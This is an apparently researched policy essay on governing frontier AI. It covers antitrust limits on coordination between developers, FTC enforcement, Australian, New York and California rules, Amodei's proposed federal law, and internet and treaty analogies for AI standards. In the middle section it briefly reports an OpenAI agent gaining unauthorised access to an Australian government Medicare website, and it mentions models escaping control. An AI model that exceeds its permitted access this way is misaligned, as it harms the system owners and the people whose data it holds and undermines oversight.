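American regulators made a similar distinction for cybersecurity in 2014. In a joint policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this from sharing prices, output, costs or business plans. By analogy, the Frontier Model Forum's members can probably keep exchanging jailbreaks, but telling one another when they plan to release their next models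 would be much riskier. Mondaq treats sharing incident reports and model vulnerabilities as safer than sharing information about release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation.

Current and former officials were mostly sceptical of a waiver:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who warned of "moat digging", said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.
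- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC immediately before Ferguson, said that existing laws already covered dangerous products.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that genuine safety work needed no exemption.

Kanter and Woodward are persuasive about shared threat data and joint testing. Their answers do little to help a developer that wants to slow down but expects to lose customers if its rivals don't. Kanter's view that companies need not coordinate assumes that each can afford to be careful alone, which Amodei disputes.

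The officials have good historical reason to be cautious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Companies that can use a forum to delay dangerous products can also use it to delay expensive safeguards, and outsiders may struggle to tell which they have done.

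Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such letters and guidance do not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though courts may find them persuasive. A 2004 law offers standards bodies more protection. Those that notify the government normally face actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law covers only bodies with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal, and it protects the organisation rather than the companies that take part. The standards authority that three developers are planning would have to become much more open to benefit.

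The first lawsuit came within about a week of Amodei's essay. Four consumers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had agreed to slow AI down. They based their complaint on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Among them were Amodei's statement that coordination on pace would need a waiver and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. The case looks difficult because the plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, not just that several executives liked the same idea. Amodei's request for permission suggests that he did not think he had an agreement yet. Altman's reply could mean that OpenAI would join one without a waiver or that it would slow down by itself.

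Even a weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to advise against useful meetings. Narrow contracts are one way to avoid this problem. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities without keeping each other's data. Unlike the accord, it would be legally binding, but only the two companies could enforce it, and it would not cover unreleased models.

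### The FTC investigates

Although Ferguson was sceptical of new rules, he used existing ones. The FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), lawyers expected the investigation to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson also became a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence task force, which is considering how far existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible.

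The investigation could give the voluntary accord some force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it would mislead customers about something that matters to them, and it has often done so with privacy policies. A company that told hospitals an independent auditor had checked its controls would be taking a legal risk if that were untrue. It is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to have "robust" controls. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the company is fined only if it violates that order.

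Companies can easily limit this risk by promising less. The FTC also acts mainly after something has gone wrong, so its powers cannot replace a duty to test a model before release.

### Australia, New York and California

Some governments therefore began to write duties of their own. They had reached very different stages by early December.

| Measure | Status | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
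| Australia's AI Standards | Plan announced on 10 November; no draft bill | Nothing yet |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in 2025; main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Register, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| New York's testing programme | Launched in 2026 | Nothing |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
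| California's executive order | Signed on 18 September | Nothing; it directs the state's own advisers |
| Joint statement by 21 countries and the EU | Issued in September | Nothing |

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this only in September. The government considered OpenAI's own disclosure inadequate, and a government review later called for mandatory reports with fixed deadlines.

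Australia's plan would create a regulator for frontier developers, backed by "significant penalties" and the technical staff of the Australian AI Safety Institute. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the announcement leaves out the start date, the size of the penalties and the threshold for which companies are covered.

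Australia has not decided whether to give companies "limited use" protection, and the decision could affect how honest their reports are. A parliamentary committee had recommended this protection, which restricts how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information to punish the company. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that companies will share less if they fear penalties, but too much protection would let a company escape punishment by confessing first. Australia accepted the review's recommendation to explore such protection but left it out of the November plan.

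New York's plan has an advantage over the White House accord because the people checking the models do not work for the companies. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a testing centre at Binghamton University and use computing power from a $500 million state partnership. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the scientists can study only what companies make public. They could test a chatbot on sale but not an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. The RAISE Act will require companies to disclose more, but it won't give the centre access to unreleased models.

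New York's 72-hour deadline is demanding by the industry's standards, since public disclosure of a harmful agent's actions took a median of 70 days, by Manifold Security's count. The two periods are not directly comparable, because New York requires a report to the state rather than to the public, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

California's law has been in force longest, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Its weakness is that developers write the frameworks they must follow. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, which suggests that a company can satisfy the law with a document that does not guide its main decisions. California has also legislated on independent auditors, a subject the White House left to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's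 September order gave experts two months to recommend further changes and sought progress on a "kill switch" for models that escape control. The order does not bind developers until legislators act on the advice.

The 21 countries and the EU cannot bind companies with a joint statement, though they could use one to prepare similar laws. The National reports that Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition on AI regulation. But Britain's AI Security Institute had no legal power to demand access to models, and in September Anthropic decided not to give it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model.

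### Amodei asks for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went well beyond the accord he had signed two months earlier. He welcomed the accord, but warned that one company's retreat from voluntary promises could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic had itself dropped its pledge to pause nine months before. His proposed federal law has five parts:

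- Developers assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers carry out compulsory tests, and the government can block an unsafe model.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels until their safeguards have caught up.

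Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety rules, so Anthropic would not gain immunity in exchange for supporting regulation.

Anthropic has started to apply parts of the plan. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it plans to try a 14-day waiting period. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require, which gives some idea of how cautious he thinks Anthropic can be on its own.

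Other developers have also asked for binding rules. Altman met congressional leaders the week OpenAI published its June framework, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The National reports that the largest developers were still calling for more oversight in December. However, they may not support the same law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and restrictive than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

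The same article describes critics who think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The politics may soon change, since Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill even if the White House dislikes it. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house.

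### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers the complaint about bureaucracy but not the charge of regulatory capture, because an industry can thrive while its rules keep newcomers out.

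Opponents of regulation are not the only people who suspect Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The proposed waiting period shows how a rule can serve both safety and a market leader. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival, and each uses its latest model to build the next. If Anthropic alone waits 75 days before each new generation, it will lose its lead within two generations, because the two waits add up to about five months. If a law makes both companies wait, both get more time for safety work and Anthropic stays four months ahead. Amodei could sincerely want the delay and also have a commercial reason to want it applied to everyone else.

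Asking for a law amounts to capture only if Anthropic and its peers control the rules once they exist. They would be more likely to control them if they could choose the licensed testers, set the capability thresholds or supply most of the regulator's staff. Amodei's plan makes control harder by allowing government testers and letting states go further. The thresholds matter most to smaller companies. If the law covered only the most capable models, a newcomer could grow for some time before it had to pay for the tests. Sacks's charge would become much more plausible if legislators set the thresholds low.

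## Whether the internet bodies are a guide for AI

Engineers and policy specialists who want a rule-making body for AI often point to the organisations behind the internet. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, a co-designer of TCP/IP, write, "We need the equivalent of IETF for AI to prevent silos and fragmentation". They also propose neutral registries, modelled on ICANN and the regional address registries, to manage shared resources such as identifiers for models and agents.

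In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) argues that neither states nor companies can govern AI alone, and that developing countries and civil society need to be included from the beginning. The Internet Architecture Board also called for multistakeholder approaches to AI in its comments on the UN's internet review, according to CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*.

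Taken together, these writers offer an argument in three steps:

1. Open technical bodies have governed a global network without a treaty.
2. AI moves faster than legislation, and its rules need expertise that few governments have.
3. Similar bodies should therefore govern AI.

Cerf and Tatipamula's claim is narrower than the third step, because they mainly want AI systems from different makers to work together. One can agree with them and still doubt that such a body could decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

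The first step has some historical support, since the IETF's protocols prevailed over the officially backed OSI family. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), reconciling competing interests within ISO made OSI so complex that engineers struggled to build compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP, which OSI was meant to replace.

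Few governments can match AI companies' expertise, but an open technical body isn't necessarily fast. McQuistin and colleagues found that the IETF's median time from first draft to publication had passed three years by 2020. ISO typically revises its standards only every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

### Two games

Whether the internet bodies are a guide for AI depends on whether companies would keep the agreements made by a similar AI body. Suppose two companies need a common format for their agents' messages. In each cell, the first number is company 1's gain and the second is company 2's.

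| | Company 2 uses A | Company 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Company 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both companies use format A, company 2 would rather they both used B, but its payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it switches alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. Reaching the agreement can still take a long time because each company wants its own format, as Simcoe found at the IETF.

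Now suppose that two developers have to decide whether to run an expensive safety test before each release.

| | Developer 2 tests | Developer 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer 1 skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer does better by skipping tests, whether or not its rival tests. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested. An agreement to test fails unless the penalty for skipping is more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that skips gets 2.5 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 0.5 instead of 1 if its rival skips, so both test.

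Developers release models repeatedly, which might let them enforce the agreement themselves. Suppose each developer tests until the other skips a test, then never tests again. A developer that skips gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If each round has at least an even chance of leading to another, the developer can expect at least one later round on average, so it has no net gain from skipping.

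This threat works only if rivals notice a skipped test and a single skip doesn't give a developer a decisive lead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that cooperation on AI is unsustainable even when players interact repeatedly, and that the temptation to defect grows with the number of players because each one gains less from its own restraint. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so their number probably matters less than the difficulty of seeing what they do.

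Penalties can be mild at first. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a similar game in which an institution records violations and raises the penalty with each one. Players who look ahead then have a reason to cooperate from the start, and the game becomes more like choosing a format. But someone still has to detect and record the violations.

The testing game also assumes that developers would rather all test than all skip. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which this isn't always true. In each round, two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of losing everything.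 Safety is better for both only if *p* is above 9/68, or about 13%.

Developers who thought the risk was lower would have no reason to agree on limits, and neither would a body that represented only them. The public might disagree with them about limits even if both accepted the same *p*, because these payoffs leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

### Which AI standards fit which game

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made a similar distinction before most of the current AI bodies existed. What he calls network standards largely maintain themselves once companies agree on them. Enforced standards limit harm to others, so they need an institution to make companies comply as well as one to write them.

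The comparison with the IETF works well for a protocol such as MCP, which is mostly a network standard, but less well for the security features inside a protocol. The IETF published the standard for encrypted web connections, HTTPS, in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017. Website owners had to pay for certificates and install them, while unencrypted connections cost them little directly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, HTTPS became widespread only after a free certificate service appeared, browsers began warning users about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites.

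They expect agent protocols to have the same trouble, and much quicker adoption leaves less time to fix mistakes. MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. They cite a study that tested MCP servers that used authorization and found flaws in how 96.6% of them let applications register.

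AI developers have an incentive to agree on a common benchmark, but also to evade it afterwards. Customers want comparable scores, so developers gain from a common test, although each would prefer one on which its own model scores well. Once they have agreed on a test, a developer with a poor score loses little by leaving it out of its advertising, and it can train its next model on similar questions. A benchmark therefore needs an independent tester who publishes all the results.

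Testing before release fits the second game, unless customers change the payoffs. If hospitals and banks refused to buy an untested model, skipping the tests might easily lower a developer's payoff by more than 1. Limits on the pace of development are harder to sustain. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 4, a penalty would have to exceed 5 to deter it, and customers are unlikely to impose one because they would get the better model sooner.

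### Secrets, bystanders and the missing root

Critics of the analogy also point to who controls the technology. Cerf and Tatipamula accept that a few big companies control AI today. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, a veteran of internet governance working groups, asks whether technical governance is relevant if the largest developers don't need interoperability. Mark Datysgeld replies in the comments that much of the progress still comes from academic and open research, especially in China.

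Commercial dominance alone doesn't rule out an open body, because companies supplied most of the IETF's participants by 2001. But public money had paid for the internet's core protocols by then, and the IETF's participants had won control of their own leadership. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition, a committee chosen by lottery can remove an IETF leader by a three-quarters vote. Bucknall and colleagues found no equivalent procedure at the Agentic AI Foundation or in MCP's own rules. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter. Participants in an "IETF for AI" would have to win such rights from companies that already hold the power.

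Secrecy is a more basic difference. The IETF works in public, but nobody should publish the details of a test that shows how a model can help someone make a weapon. Cihon suggests partial openness, in which a developer publicly commits to a standard, revealing something about its practices but not its research. This could work for a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Outsiders would still need someone with inside access to confirm that the developer follows the rule.

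AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, supports a multistakeholder approach to AI, but thinks AI "needs rules, much more than Internet Governance". He argues in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that AI carries greater risks and that AI systems can act without a human decision. The technical community could look after the internet's daily operation because little was likely to go badly wrong.

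A defender of the analogy could reply that the internet was never harmless. In 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The incident suggests that AI and the internet differ in risk only by degree, but it gives little reason to copy the internet's early approach to safety, which relied on users trusting one another.

ICANN can enforce its contracts because nearly everyone needs the same root zone. McElroy points out that AI has no root, and Datysgeld agrees that nothing equivalent is likely to appear, since people can copy an open model, retrain it and run it themselves. Governments could use other points of control, such as their own purchasing, the supply of computing power and the main distribution platforms. Datysgeld doubts these would be enough, because useful open models already run on a home graphics card with 12 to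 16 gigabytes of memory.

His examples suggest that control would be weak over small models and stronger over large ones. The open model he compares with OpenAI's GPT-4o has 397 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 200 gigabytes, far more than such a card can hold. Most of those who want to run the largest models will need a data centre, which governments can find.

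The registry of agents that Cerf and Tatipamula propose could also create some leverage. If banks and large websites refused to deal with unregistered agents, an agent that lost its registration would lose access to their services. But the registry would have no power over what a developer does inside its own laboratory.

### Washington's part

Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, thinks ICANN succeeded because of circumstances that no longer exist. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he stresses that the US government wanted to hand over management of the internet's names and addresses. ICANN could also fund itself from domain name fees, and people wanted a single internet. He argues that few people want a single AI and that most governments see national control of AI as a way to protect their languages and independence.

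The US government was also slow to hand over control. New (2006), in *New Internet Governance Proposal Would Trim US Role, Boost Private Sector*, reported that Becky Burr, a former US official who had helped set up the arrangement, was proposing to defuse disputes with more private control and international involvement. The US government kept its contract with ICANN for another ten years. ICANN therefore spent its formative years under the protection of a powerful state that other governments resented but could not easily ignore.

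An AI body could not count on similar support. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI." He was attacking a UN panel and a UN dialogue, and his complaint about bureaucracy and centralised control might not apply to a private body. The US government might therefore accept an American consortium, but governments that want their own AI would have little reason to accept its rules.

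Mok would still keep the principle of sharing power with people outside governments and large companies. Sophia Bekele, whose company lost the contest for .africa, doubts that ICANN followed it. She alleges in CircleID that ICANN advised the African Union to join its governmental committee and oppose her application there. If she is right, a powerful participant used an open procedure against a weaker participant.

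### When private standard-setting works

For one of the largest studies of private rule-making, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews about ISO, its electrical counterpart the IEC, and the board that writes international accounting standards. ISO and the IEC together produce 85% of international product standards. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they explain that governments delegate to such bodies because common rules bring economic benefits and regulators often lack the necessary expertise and resources.

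*The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) found that a country's economic power did not determine whether it prevailed in setting international standards. Those who prevailed had heard about a planned standard early and spoke with one voice. European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in accounting, because their institutions did this well in those fields. Letting anyone take part therefore isn't enough. A consumer group that learns of an AI standard when the draft appears has already missed much of the argument, while a company with staff in several countries has probably been following it from the start.

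The study also weakens the claim that private bodies govern without treaties. The IETF did, but governments have written a preference for private international standards into the WTO treaty and many national laws. The study is 15 years old and doesn't cover AI, though the European committee on AI standards, with its national delegations and well-informed companies, looks much like the bodies studied.

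Cihon is more hopeful that private standards can restrain companies. His best example is ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per site, yet by 2017 companies in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates. They paid because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved larger environmental problems.

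Cihon also expected such standards to spread less easily the further the work they cover is from a sale. A customer can ask for proof that a product is safe, but has no particular reason to ask how the developer ran an experiment two years earlier. He therefore thought safety standards for basic AI research were unlikely without a deliberate effort by the AI community. This is a serious gap because models that companies use only internally also carry risks.

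In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort compares three possible groups of members for a body that sets international AI safety standards. Government AI safety institutes would take part in each. The first group is the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
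|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Worldwide, through ISO and the IEC | Low | High | Low | Formats and connections between systems |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements, but they expose a problem. She assigns safety thresholds, which decide how much risk everyone must bear, to the group she rates least legitimate. She suggests that this group could later submit its standards to ISO and the IEC, but countries outside the group would then be commenting on a finished text.

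Fort's choice of incident plans for the United States and China is more promising. Each country benefits if the other can contain an accident, and the two can agree on a procedure without revealing what their models can do. American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies would still be an obstacle.

### Treaties and mixed systems

Some recent authors model AI governance on the control of nuclear weapons instead of the internet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements between states, so an "IAEA for AI" would have the enforcement powers that the IETF lacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews objections to this model, including the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. It reports that several authors prefer to combine features of different institutions.

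*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, alongside which existing standards bodies would continue their work. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) calls for a new international organisation led by the EU. *Position* (2026) argues for interoperability protocols like those of ISO in addition to laws, a case closer to Cerf and Tatipamula's.

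At least one leading developer, OpenAI, also wants governments in charge. In May 2026 it supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body could threaten penalties that no private forum can, but the US government had rejected global governance of AI three months earlier.

Brookings (2024) warns that more government involvement can undermine the bottom-up, adaptive features that make technical standards useful. The risk is greatest when officials choose the technical design. The US government avoided this with HTTPS by requiring its own websites to use a protocol that the IETF had already written. Similarly, a government could refuse to buy any AI model that has not passed an existing safety test, provided that someone other than the sellers has checked that the test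 is strict enough.
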